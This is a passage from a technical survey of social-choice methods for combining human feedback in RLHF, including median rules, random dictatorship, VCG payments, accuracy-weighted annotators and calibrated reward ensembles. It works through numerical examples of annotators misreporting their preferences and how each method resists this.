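The abstract of the NeurIPS version of *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still claims convergence "under appropriate policy coverage assumptions" and mentions no condition on how preferences are distributed, such as symmetry. Symmetry alone would not guarantee convergence. If half the population has $\theta = -0.9$ and the other half has $\theta = 1.1$, the distribution is symmetric around its mean of 0.1. In a sample of any odd size, the median is −0.9 or 1.1, depending on which group supplies more annotators, so the method chooses wrongly about half the time. Convergence would follow if preferences on each feature were normally distributed, because the sample median would then converge to the mean.

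For other populations, the welfare bound needs an extra term that does not shrink with more data. If features range from −1 to 1, it is enough to add twice the sum of the distances between the population's mean and median on each feature. In the 40–60 example, this term is 0.96 and the actual loss is 0.56.

The mean and median differ most when a minority cares much more than the majority, as in the Pell Grant example. If a policy could set mentioning the grant as a separate feature, the median would match the preference of the mildly annoyed 80%, as pooled RLHF did when annotators always picked the response they preferred.

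## Random dictatorship: letting one randomly drawn annotator decide

The median method discourages exaggeration only if policies can set each feature independently. A random dictatorship is a simpler way to make exaggeration pointless. Instead of combining preferences, it draws one annotator at random for each question and gives the response that person prefers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, by Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, shows that a single model can give each person the same average welfare as this lottery would, and that pooled RLHF does so under certain conditions.

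### One vector for everyone's welfare

In this framework, a model in use faces a stream of queries, each consisting of a prompt and two possible responses. Let $\alpha_z$ be the difference between the two responses' features in query $z$. Annotator $n$ prefers the first response by $\langle\alpha_z,\theta_n\rangle$, which is negative if they prefer the second. A model with parameters $\theta$ picks the first response with probability $\sigma(\langle\alpha_z,\theta\rangle)$. Compared with a model that flips a coin on every query, it gives annotator $n$ a welfare of

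$$U_n(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\langle\alpha_z,\theta_n\rangle\big(\sigma(\langle\alpha_z,\theta\rangle)-\tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

The annotator's preferences are the same in every query, so $\theta_n$ can move outside the average:

$$U_n(\theta) = \langle\theta_n,\psi(\theta)\rangle, \qquad \psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\langle\alpha_z,\theta\rangle)-\tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

The vector $\psi$ is the model's impact. It measures how much more of each feature the model delivers, on average, than coin flips would. Two models with the same impact give every annotator the same welfare, even if they behave differently on particular queries.

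Suppose the features are brevity and warmth, and three queries are equally common. Ana has $\theta = (3,1)$ and Ben has $\theta = (-1,2)$.

| Query | $\alpha_z$ | Ana's preference for the first response | Ben's preference for the first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | 9 | −3 |
| 2 | (0, 3) | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | (3, −3) | 6 | −9 |

If the model picks the first response in query $z$ with probability $\tfrac12 + t_z$, its impact is $(t_1+t_3,\; t_2-t_3)$. Each $t_z$ ranges from −½ to ½, so the possible impacts fill a hexagon with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −1). Its centre, (0, 0), is the impact of choosing by coin flip on every query. Any finite set of queries gives a convex polytope. At each corner, the model always picks the same response to a given query.

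| Policy | Impact | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's ideal | (1, 0) | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Ben's ideal | (−1, 1) | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Utilitarian optimum | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | **3** |
| Random dictatorship | (0, ½) | ½ | 1 | 1½ |

Although welfare is a complicated function of the model's parameters, it is linear in the model's impact, so a planner who knows everyone's preferences faces the standard problem of maximising a linear function over a polytope. A maximum lies at a corner, which a model with finite parameters can approach but not reach. In the example, using Ana's and Ben's average preference vector as the parameters loses 10% of the best possible total, and multiplying that vector by five cuts the loss to 0.02%.

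### Voting on each query

Suppose each annotator casts one vote per query, +1 for the first response or −1 for the second. For each query, a rule $f_z$ turns the votes into a number between −1 and 1, and the model picks the first response with probability $(1+f_z)/2$. The rule must follow a unanimous vote, and it must never move against a response that gains a vote. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every such method is strategyproof. An annotator's welfare is

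$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[f_z\,\langle\alpha_z,\theta_n\rangle\big].$$

An annotator's vote on a query affects only that query's term, and voting for the response they prefer never makes that term smaller. Honest voting therefore maximises every term. Exaggeration has no effect because a vote records only which response the annotator chose, not how strongly they prefer it. The argument also covers patterns of false votes that no single preference vector could produce, which the median method's model of lying does not cover.

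A majority vote on each query qualifies, and so does a rule that picks the first response only if two thirds of annotators prefer it. Gibbard's theorem on lotteries would exclude such rules if people could rank whole policies in any order. Here an annotator's ranking of policies is a sum of separate preferences between two responses, so more rules are possible.

However, the queries must not depend on the votes. If developers drew new pairs of responses from a policy trained on earlier votes, an annotator might vote falsely to influence which pairs were shown later.

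### Drawing the annotator

Random dictatorship is the case in which $f_z$ is a weighted average of the votes. If annotator $n$ has weight $\lambda_n$, the model follows that person's preference with probability $\lambda_n$. Drawing one annotator for all queries gives the same expected welfare as drawing a new one for each. The developer must fix the weights before seeing any reports, but annotators don't need to know them to be sure that honesty is their best strategy.

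Ana and Ben can still gain by trading votes, as annotators can under the median method. If Ben votes Ana's way on query 1 and Ana votes Ben's way on query 3, they reach the utilitarian optimum, which doubles the welfare of both. But if Ben keeps his promise, Ana would do even better by voting honestly on query 3, which would give her a welfare of 2 and leave him with ½.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can replace the obvious implementation of a random dictatorship, which trains a separate model for each annotator and picks one at random for every query. Each impact inside the polytope corresponds to a single set of parameters, and a single model can come arbitrarily close to any impact on the boundary. For Ana and Ben, the parameters of this single model are about (0.25, 0.50).

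| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship picks the first response | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Single model picks the first response | 68% | 82% | 32% |

Ana still gets ½ and Ben still gets 1. But both prefer the warmer response in query 2, and the single model fails to give it 18% of the time. Its choices in the other two queries are better on balance, which makes up for this. A user who asked only questions like query 2 would be worse off, so the theorem is less reassuring for people whose questions differ from the average.

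Maura-Rivero and colleagues draw a similar connection to pretraining, the stage before RLHF. A model that has only learned to predict text behaves roughly like a random dictatorship among the people who wrote the text, with more weight on those who wrote more.

With more than two responses to choose from, random dictatorship is bad at compromise because it never picks a response that is everyone's close second choice. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) shows that other strategyproof rules can do little better when people may hold any ranking. No strategyproof rule can guarantee a probability of more than $2/m$ to an option that beats each of the $m-1$ others by a majority. With ten options, that limit is 20%, and a strategyproof rule that gives at most a 1% chance to any option that everyone ranks below the same alternative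 must act as a random dictatorship at least 90% of the time.

Indifference between responses also causes difficulty. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension of the rule to preferences with ties is both efficient and strategyproof. For a single query with two responses, one can draw again if the chosen annotator is indifferent.

### When pooled RLHF acts like a random annotator

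Pooled RLHF fits one set of parameters $\hat\theta$ to everyone's labels. Let $\mu_z$ be the share of labels on query $z$ that favour the first response. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss is zero, which means that

$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big(\sigma(\langle\alpha_z,\hat\theta\rangle)-\mu_z\big)\,\alpha_z\Big]=0.$$

Rearranging and subtracting the coin flip from both sides gives

$$\psi(\hat\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[(\mu_z-\tfrac12)\,\alpha_z\big].$$

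The right side is the impact of a procedure that draws a random annotator for each query and follows that person's label. Pooled RLHF therefore gives each person the same average welfare as this procedure would. The result requires that people use the model on the same mix of queries as in training, and that the model picks each response with the probability the fit assigns to it. Developers often add a penalty on the size of the parameters, which shifts the impact somewhat.

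If annotators always choose the response they prefer, $\mu_z$ is the weighted share of annotators who prefer the first response. Pooled RLHF is then a form of voting by query, so it is strategyproof. If each annotator's share of the labels is also the same on every query, pooled RLHF is a random dictatorship with those shares as weights.

When labels are noisy, annotators again have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose an annotator prefers one response to another by 1. With $\eta = 1$, she picks it 73% of the time if she answers honestly, and 95% of the time if she answers as if her preference were three times as strong. If she is one of ten annotators, exaggerating raises the response's share of the labels by about two percentage points, and the model produces it more often. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that multiplying one's preference vector by a larger number always helps, so there is no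 best report.

This manipulation is mild, since she only has to pick her preferred response more consistently. If everyone did the same, the labels would approach the deterministic case and the incentive would shrink. But annotators may have to be very consistent to get close to that case. An annotator needs a choice precision of 46 to choose the better of two responses 99% of the time when the responses differ by 0.1.

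### Why the Borda count can still reward lying

In the section on standard RLHF, one of seven annotators got her favourite response chosen by lying, even though all seven labelled deterministically. The two results are consistent and come from the same equation. When every response has its own reward, that equation makes each response's predicted wins equal its Borda count. Whether an annotator can gain by lying depends on how developers use the fitted rewards.

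Suppose the model answers the six possible pairs equally often and follows the fitted probabilities. With honest labels, 15 of every 42 answers are A, 16 are B, 9 are C and 2 are D. After the lie, the numbers are 15, 14, 10 and 3. The liar is worse off, because A comes up no more often than before and some of the B answers are replaced by C and D, which she likes less. Strong optimisation against the reward instead always produces the top-scoring response, so the same small change in the totals switches the output from B to A.

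The KL penalty, which has weight $\beta^{-1}$, controls which of these situations a developer is in. If the base policy produces two responses equally often, training with $\beta = 1$ reproduces the fitted probabilities. A larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty and pushes the policy towards the response with the higher reward. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, describe the extreme case with two responses and no KL penalty. If 51% of annotators prefer one response, the policy always produces it, and a shift of two percentage points in opinion reverses the output.

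Pooled comparisons do not show how many people rank each response first (see the section on standard RLHF), so they cannot support an exact random dictatorship over three or more responses. Kim and colleagues approximate one instead. The smallest vote share a response gets against any rival is an upper limit on the share of people who rank it first, since those people would choose it over every rival. Their method gives each response a probability proportional to this limit. If A beats B and C, and B beats C, each with two thirds of the vote, the limits are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so A gets a probability of one half and B and C get a quarter each. People can still gain by lying about their lower choices, but a group that makes up a share $w$ of the population cannot raise its favourite's probability above $(1+w)/2$.

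They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. A group's manipulation raised the probability of its favourite film by an average of 6.1 percentage points under pooled RLHF, 1.2 points under Nash learning, and less than 0.1 points under a version of their method that leaned slightly towards widely supported films. But proportionality lowered the win rate against a randomly chosen film, which was 60% for the fully proportional version and 78% for pooled RLHF.

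### What it costs to ignore intensity

A vote doesn't record how much the voter cares. Suppose nine people prefer response X to response Y by 0.1 each, and a tenth prefers Y by 3. Compared with a coin flip between the two, always producing X would give each of the nine 0.05 more and the tenth 1.5 less.

| Method | Probability of X | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 0% | **1.05** |
| Pooled RLHF, honest labels with $\eta = 1$ | 47.7% | 0.05 |
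| The same, but one of the nine always picks X | 52.5% | −0.05 |
| Random dictatorship | 90% | −0.84 |
| Majority vote | 100% | −1.05 |

Random dictatorship does much worse than flipping a coin. Pooled RLHF with noisy labels does slightly better than a coin, because the nine people who prefer X pick it only 52% of the time, while the tenth picks Y 95% of the time. As in the college-admissions example, the noise reflects how strongly people prefer one option. But one of the nine can bring total welfare below the coin's by always picking X, for a personal gain of less than 0.005. If everyone always picks the option they prefer, the result is the same as random dictatorship.

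Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that for any fixed weights that count more than one person's welfare, there are populations in which random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total. Their proof, like the example, sets a strong preference against many weak ones. They measure welfare relative to the coin flip, so this result is not comparable with the distortion of Nash learning, which uses utilities from 0 to 1. They also prove that the loss is small if everyone's preference vector is close to the average.

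### Floors on harm

A planner willing to give up strategyproofness can maximise total welfare while guaranteeing each person a minimum:

$$\max_{\psi}\;\sum_n w_n\langle\theta_n,\psi\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle\theta_n,\psi\rangle \ge b_n \text{ for every } n.$$

Here $w_n$ is the weight on person $n$'s welfare and $b_n$ is that person's floor. With $b_n = 0$, nobody may end up worse off than under a coin flip. This harm-bounded alignment is still a linear problem, because each floor adds a linear constraint to the polytope. Its solution also maximizes an ordinary weighted sum that gives extra weight to the people whose floors bind. If everyone's floor is the highest minimum welfare that any policy can achieve, the method picks the max-min policy with the highest weighted total.

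Floors can greatly reduce the total gain. In the ten-person example, the best policy leaves each of the nine only 0.05 worse off, but a floor of zero rules it out. The coin flip is then the only policy allowed, and the gain of 1.05 is lost. This is as if each of the nine counted 3.3 times as much as the tenth person. A floor of −0.01 allows a total gain of 0.21.

A looser constraint allows some people to lose if average welfare rises enough. For some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, it requires $(1-\gamma)$ times each person's loss to be at most $\gamma$ times the gain in average welfare. With $\gamma = 1/3$, it allows the best policy in the example, because the average gain of 0.105 is more than twice each objector's loss.

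None of these constraints removes the incentive to lie. With floors of zero, honest reports from Ana and Ben lead to the utilitarian optimum, which gives her 1 and him 2. If she reports (6, 1) instead of (3, 1), the method chooses an impact of (2/3, 1/3), which gives her 2⅓ and him 0. The floor keeps him from doing worse than the coin flip, but her lie removes all of his gain over it.

"Harm" here means a loss by the annotator's own standards, so floors protect someone who wants insulting answers as much as anyone else. Random dictatorship has the same weakness. If 2% of annotators want the model to help with a dangerous request, it helps 2% of the time. The framework does allow constraints that don't come from any annotator, such as a cap on a feature that measures dangerous content. But a cap on the impact limits only the average over all queries, and even a single dangerous answer may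 be unacceptable.

### Four tests on human choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues compared these methods on data from four earlier projects. In the first, people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the second, 19 people involved with a food charity chose which of two recipients should get a donation. The third was Moral Machine, a large online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. The fourth was Community Alignment, a multilingual dataset of preferences over language-model responses that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced.

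The researchers fitted a linear preference vector to each participant's choices and assumed the model would face the queries in the data. For Community Alignment, they used 2,387 annotators with at least 20 choices each and reduced the responses to 15 readable features.

| Dataset | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | Average majority margin | Accuracy on unseen choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
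| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The losses are relative to the utilitarian optimum. The majority margin is the gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a query, so 0.66 means an 83 to 17 split. If every kidney query split this way and everyone cared equally, random dictatorship would lose 34%. The actual loss was less than half that, which suggests that people agreed more on the choices that mattered most to them.

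On the Community Alignment dataset, the utilitarian optimum, pooled RLHF and random dictatorship all left some annotators worse off than a coin flip. Harm floors removed these losses but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. A few annotators with binding floors accounted for most of that drop. At high choice precision, random dictatorship spread welfare most evenly in all four datasets, and pooled RLHF was second by a wide margin. In theory, the two should match when labels are deterministic and every annotator has the same weight on every query, so the gap is probably due to an uneven spread of labels.

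Losses stayed moderate because no dataset contained the pattern behind the worst case, in which a small group with intense preferences faces a large, mildly opposed majority. In the kidney and food datasets, people mostly agreed on which features were good and differed on how much they mattered. In the other two datasets, people also disagreed about which features were good, but the researchers did not find the worst-case pattern.

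The fitting method would have had trouble detecting such a group, though. Someone who always picks the same way could care a little or a lot, and the method penalizes very large fitted preferences. With about 57 choices per annotator in Community Alignment, the fit would barely show it if one person cared thirty times as much as everyone else. The Moral Machine figures are even weaker evidence, because the fitted preferences there predicted unseen choices worse than a coin flip by log loss, a measure that punishes confident mistakes (1.005 against 0.693 for a coin flip).

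The assumption of linear utility seems less worrying for these datasets. When the researchers added squared features, only the predictions for kidney allocation clearly improved. They calculated that a planner who assumed linear utilities would lose between 0.9% and 4.0% of welfare if the squared model were correct. This doesn't show that fifteen features capture what people want from a chatbot, since squaring features can't recover a concern they leave out. The guarantees are exact only if training leaves the features alone and adjusts the weights on them, but ordinary RLHF often changes the model's internal representation too.

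Developers also have to know which queries users will send. If they train on cooking questions and people ask about politics, pooled RLHF no longer matches a random annotator. The proof that honest voting is best also depends on there being only two possible responses, but a real chatbot has a vast number to choose from.

Finally, the experiments did not study misreporting. The participants were answering other researchers' questions and had no stake in a model trained on their answers. We therefore cannot tell from the data how often people with a stake would exaggerate, or whether they would trust a strategyproof method enough to answer honestly.

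## Payments and changing weights as incentives for truthful feedback

Random dictatorship removes the incentive to exaggerate by ignoring how much people care. A method that charges for influence can take intensity into account, because someone who exaggerates must pay for the influence they gain. Another approach uses no payments and instead reduces annotators' influence over later rounds when their feedback proves inaccurate.

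### Paying for the loss one causes

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism (VCG) combines ideas that three economists, William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, published between 1961 and 1973. Everyone reports what each option is worth to them in money. The mechanism picks the option $x^*$ with the highest total and charges each person for the loss their report causes the others:

$$c_i = \max_x \sum_{j\neq i} b_j(x) \;-\; \sum_{j\neq i} b_j(x^*),$$

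where $b_j(x)$ is the value that person $j$ reports for option $x$. Suppose annotator 1 values response $a$ at 3, and annotators 2 and 3 value response $b$ at 2 each. Nobody values the other response at all.

| | Honest reports | Annotator 1 claims 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported total for $a$ | 3 | **5** |
| Reported total for $b$ | **4** | 4 |
| Annotator 1 pays | 0 | 4 |
| Annotators 2 and 3 pay | 1 each | 0 |
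| Annotator 1's value minus payment | **0** | −1 |

If everyone reports honestly, annotator 2 pays 1 because, without her, $a$ would have won and given the other two a total value of 3 instead of 2. If annotator 1 lies, he gets a response worth 3 to him but pays 4 for it.

A person cannot gain by lying, whatever the others report. Their value minus their payment equals their own true value for $x^*$, plus everyone else's reported value for it, minus an amount they cannot affect. If they report honestly, the mechanism maximises this sum.

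In the multi-party example with eleven annotators, one person gained 0.1 by destroying nearly all of the others' utility. VCG would charge her 0.99 for that. In the example where nine people mildly preferred X and a tenth strongly preferred Y, VCG would pick Y, as a utilitarian would, and charge the tenth person 0.9. The nine get no compensation because the payment goes to whoever runs the mechanism.

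### Charging annotators for their effect on the answer

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adapts VCG to annotators who divide 100% between the possible answers to a question according to how much they like each one. Its example of manipulation uses a rule that takes the lowest share anyone gives each answer and rescales these shares to total 100%. One annotator's true opinion is 60–40 and everyone else's is 20–80, so the rule returns 33–67 if they all report truthfully. If she instead claims 87–13, it returns 60–40, which matches her true opinion.

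Park and colleagues assume that an annotator's loss is the distance, such as the KL divergence, between her true opinion and the combined one, plus any payment. Their method picks the combined opinion with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports and charges each annotator for the extra distance she causes the others. They prove that honesty is then always a best strategy and that the result maximises welfare, defined as the negative of total distance.

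Their experiments concern reward models for summaries and do not test the payments. To see how the charge works, suppose one annotator is at 60–40 and two are at 20–80. With KL divergence, the combined opinion is the average of the three.

| | First annotator is honest | First annotator claims 100–0 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined opinion | 33–67 | 47–53 |
| Distance from her true opinion | 0.148 | **0.036** |
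| Her payment | **0.087** | 0.310 |
| Her total loss | **0.236** | 0.346 |

The payment stops her from lying, but she pays 0.087 even when she is honest, while each of the other two pays only 0.019. The scheme therefore charges people for having unusual opinions as well as for misreporting them. It also measures everyone's loss by the same formula, so an annotator who cares a great deal counts no more than one with the same opinion who hardly cares.

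### Groups that share the cost of training

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that trains one model for several paying groups, such as hospitals in the same city. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. Training maximises the sum of the groups' rewards, weighted by size, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model.

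Without payments, a group can usually gain by exaggerating a dislike, as in the two-annotator example for multi-party RLHF. Sun and colleagues use the VCG charge to prevent this, and count the penalty in the others' total. They prove that reporting its rewards and size honestly is a best strategy for each group, and that an honest group never pays more than the model is worth to it. For common penalties such as KL, any other payment rule that guarantees honesty differs from this one only by an amount that does not depend on the group's own report. If the rewards used in training differ from the reported ones by at most $\varepsilon$, a group with $w$ members can gain at most $2w\varepsilon$ by misreporting its rewards.

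They tested the payments on Llama-2 7B, an open language model, with pairs of groups that wanted different things, such as harmlessness and humour. Exaggerating raised a group's reward, but the payment more than cancelled the gain. In a further simulation based on published scores of trained models, three groups with 4, 5 and 3 members valued helpfulness, harmlessness and humour respectively. These are the results when the helpfulness group overstated its size:

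| Claimed size | Value to the group | Payment | Value minus payment | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (true) | 1.05 | 0.62 | **0.43** | **6.94** |
| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 12 | **4.00** | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

The proof guarantees that honest reporting gives the best net result here, so the useful finding is how much a group would gain from a simple lie without payments. No people took part, and the groups could choose only among a small set of models.

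Computing the charges exactly requires one extra training run per group, to find out how well the other groups would have done without it. Developers could instead compare checkpoints saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but loses the strict guarantee of honesty. They could also stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but can make some payments negative. The payment rule does not cover Nash or max-min welfare, because those objectives are not sums of the groups' utilities.

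### When training misses the optimum

VCG guarantees that honesty is the best strategy only if the mechanism finds the option with the highest total. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, point out that finding this option is infeasible for language models, and that honesty may no longer be the best strategy if the mechanism picks a slightly worse one. The charges proposed by Sun and colleagues would have the same problem if training stopped short of the optimum.

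Their own mechanism, MOSAIC, is for advertisers who want to influence a chatbot's answer. If a user asks how to learn an instrument online, a music school and an instrument shop might both want a mention. MOSAIC works as follows:

1. A language model writes several candidate replies.
2. Each advertiser reports a reward for every candidate, either directly or through its own language model.
3. MOSAIC draws one reply at random, favouring those with a high total reward and those that the original chatbot would be likely to give.
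4. Each advertiser pays an amount calculated from the rule in the third step.

The payments use Jean-Charles Rochet's 1987 method, which fits the rule actually in use, so honesty is best on average even with only a few candidates. As the number of candidates grows, the output approaches that of an optimally trained model, although MOSAIC never changes the model's parameters. Soumalias and colleagues also adjust the payments so that each advertiser's net benefit is proportional to its contribution to total welfare. An advertiser may still lose money on a particular reply, but in experiments with a publicly available model, advertisers gained on average by taking part.

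### Who would pay, and who could afford to

Annotators normally expect to be paid for their work. Park and colleagues suggest that a government agency could collect the charges as taxes, or that companies could use personalised payments, including negative ones. A company could also pay everyone a flat fee and deduct the charge from it, since a fee that does not depend on a person's report does not affect their incentives. Under VCG, an honest participant is also never worse off than if she had stayed out. In the three-annotator example, the combined opinion without the first annotator would be 20–80, giving her a loss of 0.382, compared with 0.236 if she takes part.

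However, this argument only works for people with a stake in the model. An annotator who will never use it has no reason to pay for influence. Under Sun and colleagues' scheme, such an annotator would do best to claim to value all responses equally, because that claim costs nothing. Hospitals buying a model together, or advertisers, fit the theory much better than hired annotators do.

Unequal wealth is harder to deal with. The proofs subtract payments directly from utility, which assumes that a unit of money matters equally to everyone. If money mattered only a third as much to the helpfulness group in the simulation, claiming 12 members would raise that group's net benefit from 0.84 to 1.83 while lowering total welfare from 6.94 to 4.00. Sun and colleagues limit how intense a group can claim its preferences are by putting all reward models on a common scale, but a rich group could still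 buy influence by exaggerating its size, even if a regulator collected the charges.

VCG also protects against only one liar at a time. Suppose annotator 1 values $a$ at 3, and the other two value $b$ at 1 each. Honest reports would select $a$. If the other two both claim 4, $b$ wins by 8 to 3, and neither pays anything, because $b$ would still have won if either one of them had been absent. Neither liar can gain by going back to an honest report, so their agreement is easier to sustain than vote trading under the median method, where people had a reason to break their promises. One organisation registered as two parties could do the same alone.

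### Earning influence by being accurate

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, object that payments require complicated billing and that existing schemes assume people report only once. Their alternative is for developers who collect feedback in repeated rounds. Each annotator states a probability $\hat p_{ij}$ that the first response in comparison $j$ is the better one, and the system trains on a weighted average of these reports. It later learns from customers' experience which response was actually better, recorded as $o_j = 1$ or $0$, and updates each annotator's weight:

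$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t\Big(1 - \alpha\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat p_{ij} - o_j)^2\Big).$$

Here $m$ is the number of comparisons in the round and $\alpha$ controls how fast weights change. An annotator who believes the first response has a 60% chance of being better expects a squared error of 0.24 if she reports 60% and 0.40 if she reports certainty that it is better. An honest report always gives her the lowest expected error and therefore the highest expected weight.

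Whether annotators gain by exaggerating depends on the exact form of the update. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives an example of a cruder rule that sets the weight to 1 for an error of at most 0.2, ½ for an error of at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, the same annotator expects a weight of 0.3 if she is honest but 0.6 if she claims 80%. Hao and Duan also prove that a standard machine learning method, which shrinks weights exponentially with the squared error, encourages exaggeration.

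With a suitable $\alpha$, the system's total squared error over $T$ rounds exceeds that of the best of $N$ annotators by at most $3\sqrt{(T\ln N)/2}$. For five annotators, this bound is 0.12 per round after 500 rounds and 0.012 after 50,000.

The 2024 simulations used randomly generated preferences and outcomes. In the 2026 simulations, the most accurate of five annotators had over 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds. When the system could consult only one annotator per round, the most accurate annotator's share was close to 80% after 2,500 rounds. Hao and Duan also trained GPT-2 to judge whether a radio channel was busy, using estimates based on signal measurements, and their method beat all the alternatives they tried.

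These results assume that annotators care only about getting as much weight as possible. But someone who wants to change the policy might accept a lower weight later in exchange for a larger effect now. In the last round, they have no future weight to lose, so they could exaggerate freely.

### Accurate about what?

The radio test had a right answer, since a channel is either busy or idle. Hao and Duan (2026) give another example, traffic reports, which a platform can later check against nearly 40,000 road detectors in California. They acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing offers no such check. When people disagree about values, the developer has to choose what counts as the right answer.

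The 2024 paper scores annotators against customers' reactions, which measure popularity. Suppose 60% of customers prefer blunt answers and 40% prefer gentle ones. An annotator who always favours gentle answers has an average error of 0.6, against 0.4 for one who always favours blunt ones. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the first annotator's weight falls to 13% of the second's after 200 rounds, although both reported honestly. Either could reduce their error to 0.24 by reporting a 60% chance that a customer prefers the blunt answer. The method therefore rewards annotators for predicting customers' tastes, and they have reason to report their own preferences only if they believe that customers share them. Both papers assume this by treating an annotator's preference as their belief about the outcome.

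Agreement with the developer is another possible standard. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI screened annotators for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, partly by whether they agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. This makes sense if annotators are meant to apply the developer's standards, but not if they are meant to contribute their own. Developers cannot easily test anonymous users, so *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes weighting their feedback by a quality signal based on performance gaps between models. This also requires a standard for good performance. Discounting some people's feedback can change the results substantially. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm on 18.6% of prompts.

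### Paying annotators for agreement

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, pays an annotator according to how well her report predicts another annotator's, so it needs no verified answer. Paying the same for any agreement would encourage people to follow the majority, so a better version pays more for matching on a rarer answer.

Suppose annotators think it equally likely that 90% or 60% of people prefer response A to response B. Someone who prefers B takes her own preference as a sign that B is more popular than she expected, but still thinks another annotator has a 66% chance of choosing A. If she is paid 1.33 when both report A and 4 when both report B, she expects 1.36 for truthfully reporting B and 0.88 for reporting A. Someone who prefers A expects 1.04 for reporting A and 0.88 for reporting B.

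Peer prediction suits disagreements about values better than accuracy weights do, because a dissenter has no reason to hide her view. But if everyone agrees to report B regardless of what they think, each is paid 4. The developer also has to know what annotators expect of one another, and the payments must outweigh anything an annotator could gain by influencing the policy. Hao and Duan add that existing peer-prediction schemes are designed for one-off decisions.

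Paying for accuracy is also a weaker incentive when annotators can rely on AI assistants. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study annotators who can check an assistant's suggestion carefully or submit it unchecked. As the assistant improves, checking changes the answer less often, so the pay needed to make checking worthwhile grows without limit. They prove this for any payment based on accuracy, including payment for agreement with other annotators. In a simple version of their model, getting annotators to catch half of the assistant's mistakes takes a reward of 5 per correct answer if the assistant errs 10% of the time, and 50 if it errs 1%.

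The proposed solution is to plant mistakes in some of the assistant's suggestions and pay people a bonus for correcting them. With planted mistakes in 5% of tasks, a bonus of 10 produces the same effort however good the assistant is. A developer can plant a wrong label on a photograph, but not a wrong answer about whether a joke is offensive, because people don't agree on which answer is wrong.

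## Several reward models or policies instead of one

Payments and accuracy weights, like most of the earlier methods, produce a single policy for everyone. Developers could instead train several reward models that disagree in the same proportions as people do, then train a policy on each. The system can then show a user several answers, let the user pick a policy, or pick a policy at random.

### Matching the split on every pair

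Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a small ensemble of reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ that sum to 1. For any two responses, the ensemble's predicted share is the total weight of the reward functions that score $y$ above $y'$:

$$\hat p(x,y,y') = \sum_{j=1}^k \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y) > r_j(x,y')\big].$$

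The ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated when $\mathbb{E}[(\hat p - p^*)^2] \le \varepsilon$, where $p^*$ is the share of annotators who prefer $y$ and the expectation is over prompts and pairs of responses from the base policy.

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B. A single reward function that ranks A higher predicts 100%, a squared error of 0.09. Two reward functions with opposite rankings and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 have no error. Now add a second prompt, where 60% prefer C to D. The same two weights can only produce shares of 0, 30, 70 or 100%, so a perfect match needs a third reward function. There is more than one way to add it:

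| What the reward function prefers | Weight in ensemble 1 | Weight in ensemble 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A and D | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.3 |
| B and D | 0.3 | 0 |

In ensemble 1, 30% of the weight opposes the majority on both prompts, compared with none in ensemble 2. We cannot tell from anonymous shares which ensemble is closer to the truth, so the reward functions need not correspond to real groups of people. Halpern and colleagues accept this and look for any ensemble that matches the shares.

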